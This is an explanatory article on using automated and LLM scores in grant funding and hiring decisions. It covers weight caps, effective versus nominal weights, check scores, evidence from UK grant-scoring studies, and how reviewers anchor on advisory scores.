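# Human override and limits on score weight in automated funding and hiring decisions

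## How automated scores enter funding and hiring decisions

An automated score is a number, rank or label that software gives an application to predict or judge its merit. Research funders, charitable foundations, lenders and employers use such scores to sort applicants for a limited number of grants, loans or jobs. Some organisations treat the score as advisory, meaning that it informs a decision but no rule makes it decisive. Others let the software reject applications without anyone reading them. Organisations can limit the damage from a bad score by capping how much it counts, giving a person the power and the duty to overrule it, and auditing who gets selected.

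### The path of an application

When a researcher answers an open call, the funder first checks whether she is eligible, for example whether her budget is under the ceiling or she finished her doctorate recently enough. Software can apply these rules, and if it gets a date wrong, she can point to the error. Some funders then pre-screen, removing applications before full human assessment. A proposal rejected at this stage never gets the expert reviews that might have contradicted its score. Expert reviewers assess the remaining proposals, the funder ranks them on the results and draws up a shortlist, and a panel or board makes the final decision. Funders can use an automated score at any of these points, as an additional review, a tie-breaker or advice in the panel's papers.

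Most funders have so far used software only for supporting tasks. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook based on two years' work with 13 research funders, lists the current uses as checking eligibility, matching proposals to reviewers, checking for similarity between proposals and controlling the quality of reviewers' comments. Even matching can change who wins funding, because the software has more data on common disciplines and may favour their experts as reviewers.

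Some funders are testing a larger role for AI, though. From October 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, is testing desk rejection by its own staff and preparing a retrospective trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a project on four possible roles for AI: sifting out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising the other reviews, and scoring single criteria such as originality. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has already tried AI scoring before review. Estonia's research council plans its own test, and ERR News' *Prorector* reports objections from Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu, who asked how an applicant could challenge a decision influenced by an AI assessment.

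Software tends to be used earlier in hiring than in funding. The applicant fills in an online form, and the employer's system filters applicants by qualifications and then scores and ranks their CVs. It may also score an online test. A recruiter then interviews the shortlisted applicants and makes an offer. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, employers mostly automate these early steps, before any direct human contact, and do so for jobs that attract many applicants or applicants with short CVs. The ICO's March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many such employers probably rely on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Its evidence comes from just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk, so it cannot show how common the practice is.

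### Why organisations want scores

The most obvious reason for using automated scores is the number of applications. Applications to 12 research funders rose by 17 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. Growth ranged from 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The European Research Council's latest Starting Grant call, for early-career researchers, drew 7,710 proposals, 60 per cent more than the year before, and about one in 20 is expected to win, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* gives the previous round's success rate as 8.8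 per cent.

AI does not fully explain that jump. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that the council had just opened the call to anyone up to ten years past the doctorate, whereas the old window was two to seven years. The council also planned a smaller budget, which lowers the success rate further.

UKRI has to review 16,000 applications a year and took a median of 195 days to process applicant-led bids in 2025-26, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

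Employers also receive many applications for each job. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) counted 141 applications per graduate role in its annual UK survey, and *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) gives 86 for 2023. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) cites a figure from Greenhouse of about 254 applicants for each of its clients' adverts, though Greenhouse sells hiring software and so has an interest in the problem. Yet only 16 per cent of the employers in the ISE survey already use AI in recruitment, and another 29 per cent plan to within a year, according to *AI use in CVs and interviews challenges recruiters’ efforts to assess candidates* (2026).

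It is unclear how much applicants' own use of AI drives the growth in applications. FE News' *AI fears drive more students and graduates to make high-volume job applications* reports that, in a survey of 5,000 students and graduates, 66 per cent of those who had applied for 101 to 200 jobs used AI to write CVs and cover letters, compared with 40 per cent of those who had applied for 20 or fewer. This is equally consistent with AI leading people to apply for more jobs by making it easier, and with people who apply for many jobs using AI to save time.

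For grants, the best evidence comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They obtained confidential proposals, both funded and unfunded, that two US universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract a large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, had written or reworked. Use rose sharply from 2023. They then compared proposals by the same researcher. At NIH, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM involvement was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. They found no significant link at NSF. Proposals with more LLM involvement were also more similar in content to what the agency had funded the year before. These are correlations within two universities, and researchers may well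 use LLMs more for their safer ideas.

Accounts also differ on the quality of the extra applications. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports, from the 12-funder study, that only 5 per cent of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2018. Moora, who has sat on a European Research Council panel, told ERR News that she had to read many more proposals that seemed largely machine-written, and that she found them dull and short of ideas. Both could be right if AI improves the prose enough to pass a threshold without improving the idea. In that case, polished prose would be a weaker sign of a good proposal than it used to be, both for reviewers and for scoring software that reads the same text.

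The last argument for scores is that human reviewers disagree. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, on which 0 means that scores reflect nothing the reviewers share and 1 means perfect agreement. It reached 0.4 with three reviewers per application and 0.7 with nine. Those figures roughly fit the standard formula for averaging independent judgements,

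$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1},$$

where $r_1$ is the reliability of one reviewer and $r_k$ that of the average of $k$. Working back from 0.4 gives about 0.18 for a reviewer alone, which is very low. Software can apply one reading to every application at little cost. But reviewers who err in different directions partly cancel each other out, while a program repeats its mistake on every application that triggers it.

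### What each kind of score reproduces

Developers can build a scoring system by training a model on past applications labelled "funded" or "rejected" (or "hired" or "not hired"). The model finds the features that separate the two groups, and its score for a new application estimates how likely earlier panels would have been to choose it. If those panels favoured famous universities, applications from those universities will score higher. Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that funders who select this way risk repeating the problems of the current system, and that such models will probably work poorly for projects with radically new ideas or unusual combinations of disciplines. These projects are low-precedent cases, meaning that they resemble few of the past applications used to build the system. The drift that Qian and colleagues found would make matters worse, since a proposal that an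 LLM has made more like last year's awards should score higher under a model trained on those awards.

Training a model on later performance, such as whether a borrower repaid, how a manager rated a new employee, or how many papers a grant produced, avoids copying the old panels directly. The model still reproduces whatever the measure captures, including a manager's prejudices, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. At NIH, Qian and colleagues found that higher LLM involvement in proposals was associated with about 5 per cent more publications but no significant increase in highly cited ones. A model trained to predict paper counts could learn to favour those proposals, while one trained to predict highly cited papers would be less likely to.

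An LLM that applies written criteria needs no archive of past decisions. Staff give it the proposal and the rubric and ask for a judgement. What it reproduces is harder to pin down: a reading of words like "original" or "feasible" that comes from its general training text and from the instructions around the rubric. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a careful version. This funder at Stanford University receives over 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists roughly 15. LLM agents wrote background analyses of each proposal, and a final agent then judged over a thousand head-to-head matches between proposals. The Elo system, familiar from chess, turned the results into a ranking. If proposals A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

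$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

and a win raises A's rating in proportion to $1-E_A$, so that beating a strong rival counts for more. The whole exercise took two days and cost roughly $200, against about $3,000 for the usual human screening. Ratings of this sort give an order within one pool. They do not show whether any proposal in the pool is good enough to fund.

### False rejections and false acceptances

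A hypothetical funder receives 1,000 eligible applications and can make 50 awards, about the ratio in the latest Starting Grant call. If three people read every application, it needs 3,000 reviews. Instead, it has software score all 1,000 and reject the lowest 600. Three reviewers read each of the remaining 400, which takes 1,200 reviews. The best 100 go to a panel, which picks 50. In this example, the software rejects 10 of the 50 applications that people would have picked if they had fully assessed all 1,000.

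Those 10 are false rejections, meaning that full assessment or later results would have shown that they deserved selection. The panel still has 50 awards to give, so 10 go to applications that full assessment would have turned down, which are false acceptances. The two errors are equal in number here, but the funder is much more likely to notice the false acceptances. It pays for those 10 projects, reads their reports and may see them disappoint, but it learns nothing about the 10 it wrongly rejected.

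An organisation observes later performance only for the people it selected, so it cannot see which of its rejections were mistakes. This is called the selective labels problem. A lender, for example, never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model trained on later performance has the same problem, because its training data contain no outcomes for people rejected by earlier decisions.

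Ordinary accuracy figures make the gap easy to overlook. The imaginary funder's software was right about 590 of its 600 rejections, more than 98 per cent, but the 10 it got wrong were a fifth of the 50 best applications. If staff reread a random 100 of the 600, they would find fewer than two of those 10 on average, and about one time in six they would find none.

The same gap weakens the tests that funders run on their own systems. Stanford Impact Labs checked its AI rankings against four years of its own decisions, covering more than 200 applications, and found the AI as good as its generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals it had eventually funded. But proposals that people screened out early could not be funded, so the AI gets no credit in this comparison for identifying good proposals that people missed. Research on AI-written proposals has the same problem. *LLM Signals in Funded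 Grants* (Naser, 2026) analyses 221,425 abstracts from NSF, NIH and UKRI, but all of them won funding, so they cannot be used to determine whether LLM-assisted proposals win more often.

Full assessment is itself an unreliable standard for comparison. With reviewer agreement at 0.4, a different three reviewers per application would have chosen a partly different 50 and rejected some of the ten "lost" proposals anyway.

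### What each safeguard is meant to catch

A weight cap limits how much an automated score may contribute to the final result. It keeps a wrong score, whether too low or too high, from overriding accurate evidence from other sources, such as reviewers' opinions of a proposal. The cap works only where other evidence exists. At the imaginary funder, the 600 applications that the software rejected have no reviewers' marks, so a cap at the ranking stage would do nothing for them.

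Human reviewers are given the power to override scores mainly to correct those false rejections. An override is a recorded human decision that departs from the score's recommendation, and a referral rule determines which applications a person sees. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applications are low-precedent cases and 80 of these fall below the software's cutoff. Sending each of the 80 to three reviewers would take 240 of the 1,800 reviews that pre-screening saved. Whether this corrects any false rejections depends on the reviewers, who may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

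Auditors of selection look for errors that form a pattern by comparing how often different types of applicants succeed, grouped by sex, ethnicity, career stage, institution, region or degree of novelty. They often use an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. The comparison can show that the software rejects applicants from one region twice as often as the rest, which no reviewer could notice from a single file, and it requires no data on later performance. However, a gap in the rates does not prove that the software judged anyone wrongly, and the ten false rejections would not show up in the rates if they fell evenly across every group.

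## Limiting how much a score counts

The simplest weight cap is a number in a formula. Software and people each score every application, and the organisation combines the two scores:

$$F = wA + (1-w)H$$

$F$ is the final result, $A$ is the automated score, $H$ is the human score (usually an average over reviewers), and $w$ is the nominal weight, meaning the weight written into the rules. A funder that sets $w$ at 0.3 will probably tell applicants that software counts for 30 per cent of the result, but in practice it could count for far more or far less.

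### Nominal and effective weight

A score affects who wins only to the extent that it separates applications from one another. Suppose an automated score has a weight of 0.3 in the final result and the reviewers' score has a weight of 0.7, with both on a scale from 0 to 100. The automated scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20. The reviewers give most proposals between 65 and 75, with a standard deviation of 5. A proposal one standard deviation above average gains 0.3 × 20 = 6 points in the final result if the lead is on the automated score, but only 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points if it is on the reviewers' score.

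The effective weight of a score is the share of the differences between final results that it in fact produces. The usual measure of those differences is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the two scores are uncorrelated, their contributions to the variance simply add up, and the automated score's share is

$$\frac{6^2}{6^2+3.5^2}=\frac{36}{48.25}\approx 0.75.$$

The funder promised 30 per cent and delivered 75. If the scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_H$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the automated score's effective weight is

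$$e_A=\frac{w^2\sigma_A^2+w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}{w^2\sigma_A^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_H^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}.$$

By convention, this formula splits the two scores' overlap equally between them. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's share of the variance is unambiguous only when the components are uncorrelated.

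NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, gives an extreme case from teacher evaluation. A district weights test results and classroom observations at 50 per cent each, but every teacher gets the same observation score. All the differences between teachers' overall scores then come from the test results, so their effective weight is 100 per cent. Similarly, if a grant panel marks nearly every proposal "very good", the software's scores effectively decide which ones are funded.

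This happens in Colorado's school ratings. In rating high schools, the state gives students' academic growth a weight of 40 per cent, and achievement and readiness for work or college 30 per cent each, because it considers growth the best sign of a good school. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, calculated the effective weights for 420 high schools. Growth had the lowest effective weight, at 28.7 per cent, and achievement had the highest, at 38.8 per cent. The variance of the achievement scores was nearly three times that of the growth scores.

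The usual fix is to standardise both scores before combining them, by subtracting each score's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that both have a standard deviation of 1. In the example above, this cuts the software's share from 75 per cent to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 per cent. That is below the promised 30 per cent because variance depends on the squares of the weights. To give the software an effective weight of 30 per cent when the standardised scores are uncorrelated, the funder would have to set its weight in the formula at about 40 per cent. The gap between the stated and effective weights shrinks as the correlation rises. Colorado's three measures correlate at 0.60 to 0.69, and when Shear and Nath standardised them, growth had an effective weight of 40.7 per cent, almost exactly what the state intended.

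Shear and Nath point out that standardising has drawbacks. Standardised scores can be negative, which is hard to explain to the people who receive them. The scores also depend on who else is in the pool, so results from different years are not comparable.

The effective weight also changes from one stage to the next. Suppose a funder standardises both scores over all applicants, shortlists the top quarter on human scores alone, and then applies the formula with $w$ = 0.3 to the shortlist. If the human scores follow a normal curve, their standard deviation on the shortlist is only about half that in the full pool, and the software's effective weight rises from 16 to about 43 per cent. The funder therefore has to standardise both scores again within the shortlist.

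The same arithmetic applies when people do the scoring. UKRI is also trialling a weighted multi-criteria assessment, meant to balance excellence against the strategic aims of each funding call. If reviewers' marks vary widely on excellence but little on strategic fit, the published weights will mislead applicants, because excellence will affect the ranking more than its weight suggests. With automated scores, the difference between a score's published weight and its actual influence can also matter legally, since some laws refer to how much a score counts.

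### Limits on what a score can do to one application

Even when scores are properly standardised, giving the software's score a 30 per cent weight can lead a funder to reject a proposal that people rank near the top. The imaginary funder has 1,000 applications and 50 awards, and we assume for now that people and software both score every application. Reviewers place one proposal two standard deviations above average, which is about 23rd. The software places it one standard deviation below average, perhaps because the idea is unlike anything in its training data. The proposal's combined score is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If both scores follow a normal curve and correlate weakly, at 0.26, the cutoff for the top 50 is about 1.37, so the proposal fails. A modest weight decides the outcome more easily when the call is more competitive.

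A limit on ranks prevents this. The funder ranks applications on human scores and lets the automated score move each one by at most, say, five places. The proposal in 23rd place can fall only to 28th, so it still wins. Applications that people rank 45th or higher are certain to win, and those ranked 56th or lower cannot. The software can affect the outcome only for the ten in between, which compete for five awards. The funder can state this worst case before the call opens, which it cannot do with a weight. A limit on points works similarly, but the number of awards at stake depends on how tightly the human scores cluster around the cutoff.

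If the score is used only to break ties, its influence depends on how many ties there are. Three reviewers who each give a whole number from 1 to 6 can produce only 16 different averages. If 400 applications share those 16 values, the tied groups average 25 applications each, and groups in the middle of the scale are larger. If the cutoff falls inside such a group, the software could decide a dozen awards or more. A funder can reduce the number of ties by asking reviewers to use a finer scale.

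Another design counts the software as one reviewer among several. If $k$ people submit reviews, the software's nominal weight is $1/(k+1)$. Applications to UKRI usually have between two and six reviewer scores, so an additional machine review would count for between a seventh and a third of the result. It would count most for applicants whose human reviewers failed to reply.

### Check scores

Essay testing offers a precedent for giving an automated score no direct weight. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for entry to graduate school, developed e-rater, a program that scores essays on features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation. ETS counted more than 1.3 million essay responses on the exam in 2012, which explains the appeal of automated scoring.

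Under the check-score method, one person marks the essay and e-rater also scores it. If the two scores agree closely enough, the human mark is the final result. If not, a second person marks the essay, and the result is based only on the human marks.

*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) reports a test of the method on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. Bridgeman used each person's score from one sitting, based on at least four human readings, as the standard. He then checked how closely different methods of scoring the other sitting matched it.

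| Scoring method, per essay | Within half a point of the standard |
|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
| Two people | 76.6% |
| One person averaged with e-rater | 77.7% |

The check required a second reader only about 15 per cent of the time, yet it provided about 70 per cent of the benefit of having two readers for every essay. However, the differences between the methods were small, and the organisation was evaluating its own product.

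A check score still has some influence, because it determines who gets a second reading. Suppose a tired reader gives two mediocre essays the same overly generous mark. If e-rater scores only one of them low, a second person reads that essay and probably lowers its mark, while the other essay keeps its generous one. This influence is much weaker than a direct weight, and the extra readings can help. Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, biased the scoring model to imitate training on a less able group of test takers. The need for extra human readings rose by 5 to 8 per cent, and agreement between overall writing scores improved, presumably because more essays got a second reader. The method cannot catch an error that the person and the program share, because an essay gets no second reading when their scores agree.

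Bridgeman's results also count against using the machine's score only as a check, since averaging it with the human score did slightly better. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for letting e-rater count towards the result. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide for test takers, the GRE now averages the human and machine scores when they closely agree and uses two people when they do not. The machine score's nominal weight therefore went from zero to a half, but it can move the result away from the human score by at most half of the permitted disagreement.

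### Why a cap fails after pre-screening

None of these designs helps the 600 applications that the imaginary funder's software rejects before review. Those applications have no $H$, so the automated score in effect has a weight of 100 per cent.

The published figures can hide this. Suppose the funder ranks the remaining 400 with $w$ = 0.3, using scores standardised for the full pool. Only applications with high automated scores passed the screening, so those scores now vary much less. On a normal curve, the standard deviation among the top 40 per cent is about 0.56 of the original. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the software's effective weight in the final ranking is about 5 per cent. The funder could truthfully publish that figure even though the software alone had turned down 60 per cent of applicants.

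A cap that covers the whole process must limit how many applications the score may remove without a person reading them. It must also keep the human score independent of the automated one. If reviewers see the automated score before they give their own, it may affect the result twice, once through $w$ and again through $H$.

### What weight a score deserves

An organisation can set $w$ in several ways. Neumann (2021) lists equal weights, a regression on the organisation's own data, published meta-analyses and the judgement of experts. In principle there is a best answer, and it depends on three correlations. Let $r_A$ and $r_H$ be the validities of the two scores, meaning how strongly each correlates with what the organisation wants to predict, and let $\rho$ again be the correlation between the scores. For standardised scores, the weight that makes $F$ the best predictor is

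$$w^*=\frac{r_A-\rho\,r_H}{(r_A+r_H)(1-\rho)}.$$

The numerator shows why the best weight for a valid score can be zero. Suppose the human score has a validity of 0.5 and the automated score 0.3. If they correlate at 0.26, the best weight for the automated score is about 29 per cent. If they correlate at 0.6, it is zero, because everything useful in the automated score is already in the human one. Above 0.6, the formula gives a negative weight, which no funder could defend to applicants.

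A cap somewhat below the best weight also reduces validity very little, provided that the human score is the more valid of the two. In the example with a correlation of 0.26, people alone have a validity of 0.50 and the best combination reaches 0.53. Halving the software's weight to about 15 per cent still gives 0.52, and raising it to 50 per cent gives 0.50.

### Evidence from UK grant applications

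Until recently, funders had almost no data to estimate these correlations for research proposals. The largest test so far is in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, by Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (September 2026). They obtained 2,267 applications to four open calls from 2023, along with the scores given by reviewers and panel members. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) ran two of the calls, and its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran the other two.

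Because the data were confidential, the team could use only models that ran in a secure environment without internet access. They tested DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with instructions based on the councils' published criteria. LLMs give varying answers to the same question, so the team asked each Gemma model to score each proposal ten times, with different wordings, and averaged the scores. They compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

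The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, did best. Its scores correlated at 0.26 with the average reviewer score and at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores. Individual reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.24, so by this measure the model was slightly worse than an additional reviewer.

It did much worse against individual panellists, correlating with them at 0.14, while they correlated with one another at 0.38. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists agree more because they interpret the scale more consistently. But panellists also saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, which would make those scores more similar whether or not it made them more accurate.

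An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), found a similar level of agreement in very different material. It used 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994, and the average correlation between the models and the experts was 0.22. The best result, 0.33, came from the same Gemma model when it read only titles and summaries, and fell to 0.24 with the full text. Even 0.33 was only 56 per cent of the correlation between the human reviewers.

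The UK figures probably understate what software can do. The models were small or medium-sized and received only the "vision" and "approach" sections, without the applicants' track records or budgets. Disagreement among reviewers also limits how closely any score can match theirs. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, even a perfect measure of what reviewers agree on would correlate at only about 0.70 with the average of three reviewers' scores.

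That reasoning also gives a rough estimate of how much weight such a model deserves. If merit is whatever reviewers tend to agree on, and the model's errors are unrelated to theirs, then the correlations above imply that one reviewer's scores correlate with merit at 0.49 and the model's at 0.38. These numbers predict a correlation of 0.26 between the model's scores and the average of three reviewers, which is what the researchers observed.

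| Who scores the proposal | Best weight for the model | Correlation with merit |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | – | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and the model | 30% | 0.67 |
| Three reviewers | – | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and the model | 24% | 0.73 |
| Four reviewers | – | 0.75 |

Under these assumptions, the model adds a bit more than half of what another person would add. This estimate is too high if the model and the reviewers share a bias, such as favoring polished prose, because the calculation would then count that bias as merit.

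Averaging the raw scores would not have given the model these weights, because the standard deviation of its scores was only about a third of the reviewers'. A nominal weight of 30 per cent would have been an effective weight of about 6 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent after standardising. The example at the start of the section had the opposite problem, because the software spread its scores too widely.

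Agreement this low makes check scores less useful for grants than for essays. E-rater's scores correlated with human markers' scores at 0.76. If scores follow a normal curve, a threshold that sends 15 per cent of essays to a second reader would send about 43 per cent of these grant applications to one. The second reviewer would often disagree with the first, so the funder might as well give every proposal another reviewer.

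Thelwall and colleagues consider the model too weak to replace experts at the final panel stage. They think it might replace one of the initial reviewers, check for bias, or help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. It might also serve as an alternative to a lottery where funders already use one. The gain would be modest, since the model picked the proposal that reviewers preferred from a pair between 57 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

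Early rejection is riskier, because no cap applies at that stage. On the same rough assumptions, a funder that used this model to reject the lowest 60 per cent of 1,000 applications would lose about 14 of the best 50, compared with about two if it rejected only the lowest 20 per cent.

### The objection that caps cost accuracy

Many psychologists would say that organisations should limit people's discretion rather than the formula. Their research compares holistic combination, in which experts weigh the evidence in their heads, with mechanical combination, in which a fixed rule gives each piece of the same evidence an explicit weight. The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous in the 1950s. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) returns to it and opens with parole decisions.

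The best evidence on hiring is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues of 25 samples from 17 studies. Predictions made by formula had an average correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' holistic judgments. For students' grades, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.48. With one partial exception, the experts had all the information the formulas used, and often more.

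The main explanation is that experts are inconsistent. An expert may give the interview a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next, and these adjustments mostly add noise. According to Kuncel and colleagues, a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert does.

The formulas' advantage over experts is more secure in some cases than in others. Some formulas had been fitted to the same people whose performance they predicted, which exaggerates their accuracy. When Kuncel and colleagues estimated how the formulas would do with new applicants, the figure for job performance fell to 0.40, still well above the experts' 0.28. The figure for promotion fell from 0.42 to 0.36, the same as the experts'. In one sample of only 38 graduate students, faculty ratings were more accurate than the formula (0.74 versus 0.54).

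A weight cap is itself a mechanical rule, so this research is a weaker objection to caps than it seems. The formulas in the meta-analysis often included human ratings from interviews and assessment exercises. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but bad at combining it. This is a reason not to give panel members an advisory score and let them decide how much weight to give it, but it is no objection to having people and software score separately and then combining the results with fixed weights.

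A cap can still make decisions much less accurate when the automated score predicts much better than human judgement. Suppose a set of validated tests correlates at 0.44 with job performance, a manager's overall impression correlates at 0.28, and the two correlate at 0.5 with each other. The best weight for the tests is then 83 per cent, which gives a combined correlation with performance of 0.45. A cap of 30 per cent reduces that to 0.37, which is still better than the manager alone but loses nearly half of the possible improvement. For such cases, Kuncel and colleagues suggest restricting human judgement instead, by having experts start from the mechanical score, make only limited adjustments and record their reasons.

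Whether that is good advice depends on what the formula predicts. The studies of job performance relied heavily on supervisors' ratings, and a formula that predicts those ratings well will also predict supervisors' prejudices. Promotion has a similar problem, since managers decide who gets promoted. When the target is flawed, a validity of 0.44 overstates how much better the formula is at finding good employees.

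Funders have even less evidence to check a score against. Thelwall and colleagues argue that grant proposals have no gold standard. Reviewers often disagree sharply and tend to be harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Later results are not a fair measure either, since a sensible vaccine project may fail because of unforeseeable side effects.

Past reviewer scores are an especially poor basis for choosing a weight. If the target is the reviewers' average, then $r_H$ equals 1, $r_A$ equals $\rho$, and the best weight for the software is zero, however closely it agrees with the reviewers. Close agreement can support replacing some reviewers with software, but to justify giving the software weight alongside them, the funder has to show, or assume, that it measures something about merit that they miss.

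Kuncel and colleagues also argue that formulas are slow to go out of date, because the demands of jobs change slowly and formulas keep most of their accuracy even when the ideal weights shift. Research is less stable. Thelwall and colleagues think that human experts might be more open than a model to proposals on an emerging problem, such as a new virus. A model could have a respectable average correlation with merit and still misjudge every proposal of this kind. A cap on the model's weight limits the damage and lowers overall accuracy only slightly. With three reviewers and the correlations from the UK study, halving the weight from 24 to 12 per cent lowers the estimated correlation with merit from 0.73 to 0.72.

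## How reviewers respond when they see the score

A funder can keep an automated score out of its formula altogether and still let it decide who wins, because reviewers who see the score may move their own marks towards it. Suppose a reviewer would have given a proposal the mark $J$ without seeing the automated score $A$, and that the score pulls her a fraction $a$ of the way towards it. She then submits

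$$H=(1-a)J+aA.$$

With the pull $a$ included, the automated score has a total weight of $w+(1-w)a$ in the formula $F = wA + (1-w)H$. If $w$ is 0.3 and $a$ is 0.25, the total is 0.475. If the rules give the score no weight, its total weight is still 0.25.

The effect on the ranking can be even larger. In the earlier example, the automated scores had a standard deviation of 20 and the reviewers' marks a standard deviation of 5. With a pull of 0.2, the score contributes 0.2 × 20 = 4 points of standard deviation, and the reviewers' own opinions contribute 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. If the two are uncorrelated, an advisory score produces half of the variance in the final results.

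### Why reviewers move, and how to measure it

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has seen and adjust it too little. A reviewer who reads "82" before she opens a proposal may look for reasons to go slightly above or below 82 instead of forming her own mark. With automation bias, she assumes that the software would have found any serious problem, so she doesn't look for one. She may also sensibly decide that a careful reading isn't worth an hour of her time if the score is usually right. Or she may accept the score when it agrees with her view and dismiss it when it doesn't, so that it mainly makes her more confident in her existing preferences.

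Psychologists usually measure the pull of advice by asking for a judgement, showing the advice, and asking again. The weight of advice is

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final judgement}-\text{first judgement}}{\text{advice}-\text{first judgement}}.$$

If a reviewer first gives a proposal 60, sees an automated score of 80 and changes her mark to 65, the weight of advice is 5/20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it.

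The measure is undefined when the reviewer and the software agree from the start. It also doesn't show whether the reviewer was right to change her mark, since going from 60 to 65 is a mistake if the proposal deserved 55. And someone who has just committed to a mark may be reluctant to change it, so the measure could understate how much the score influences a reviewer who sees it before choosing a mark.

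The main hiring experiments compared choices made with advice to choices made without it, and did not collect a first judgement on each candidate.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. To get applicants whose real performance it knew, the team first asked just over 500 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and then to play a trust game. In the game, each person received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

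The researchers trained two models for each task. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades, and 477 saw the generic model's. The grades came with a breakdown by characteristic, and the researchers warned the generic model's group that relying on the software could lead them to discriminate. Recruiters earned more if their chosen applicant had done more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs had paid back more.

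Participants made little use of the advice. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software, but the groups with software earned no more than the group without it. Participants were also no more likely to follow the fair software than the discriminatory software.

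Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. On their own, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair software eliminated the bias against men but did not reduce the bias by nationality. With the generic software, the gender bias reversed to disadvantage women, and participants also discriminated against Italians. A reviewer who follows the score in a few extra cases out of a hundred would hardly notice its influence, but the software pushed everyone in the same direction, so those cases added up.

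Sixty per cent of participants had said beforehand they preferred German applicants. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair software to favour the candidates they liked, and followed the generic software more often when it matched their preferences.

I would expect that pattern even from a reviewer who isn't selective about advice at all.

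A reviewer who gives the software's advice a small, fixed weight and her own preferences a fixed weight will still agree with the software more often when its advice matches her preferences. Selective acceptance would mean that the software influences her more when its advice suits her. Preferences had the same effect on choices in all three groups, which suggests that this didn't happen.

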